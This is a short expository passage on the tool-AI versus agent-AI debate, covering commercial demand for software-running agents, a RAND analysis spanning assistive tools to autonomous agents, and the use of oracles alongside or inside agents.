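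In 2026, companies sell agents that write and run software as well as systems that answer questions, which supports Gwern's prediction about demand. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written by critics of these companies, attributes this to agents making business sense and users wanting them. However, a RAND analysis of the economic effects treats a world of purely assistive tools and a world of autonomous, self-replicating agents as two extremes, and many current products fall between them.

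Oracles can still be useful when there is demand for agents, because the same company can sell agents and use an oracle for its own forecasts. It can also put an oracle inside an agent, as Dai proposed in his "Superintelligent Agents" entry.
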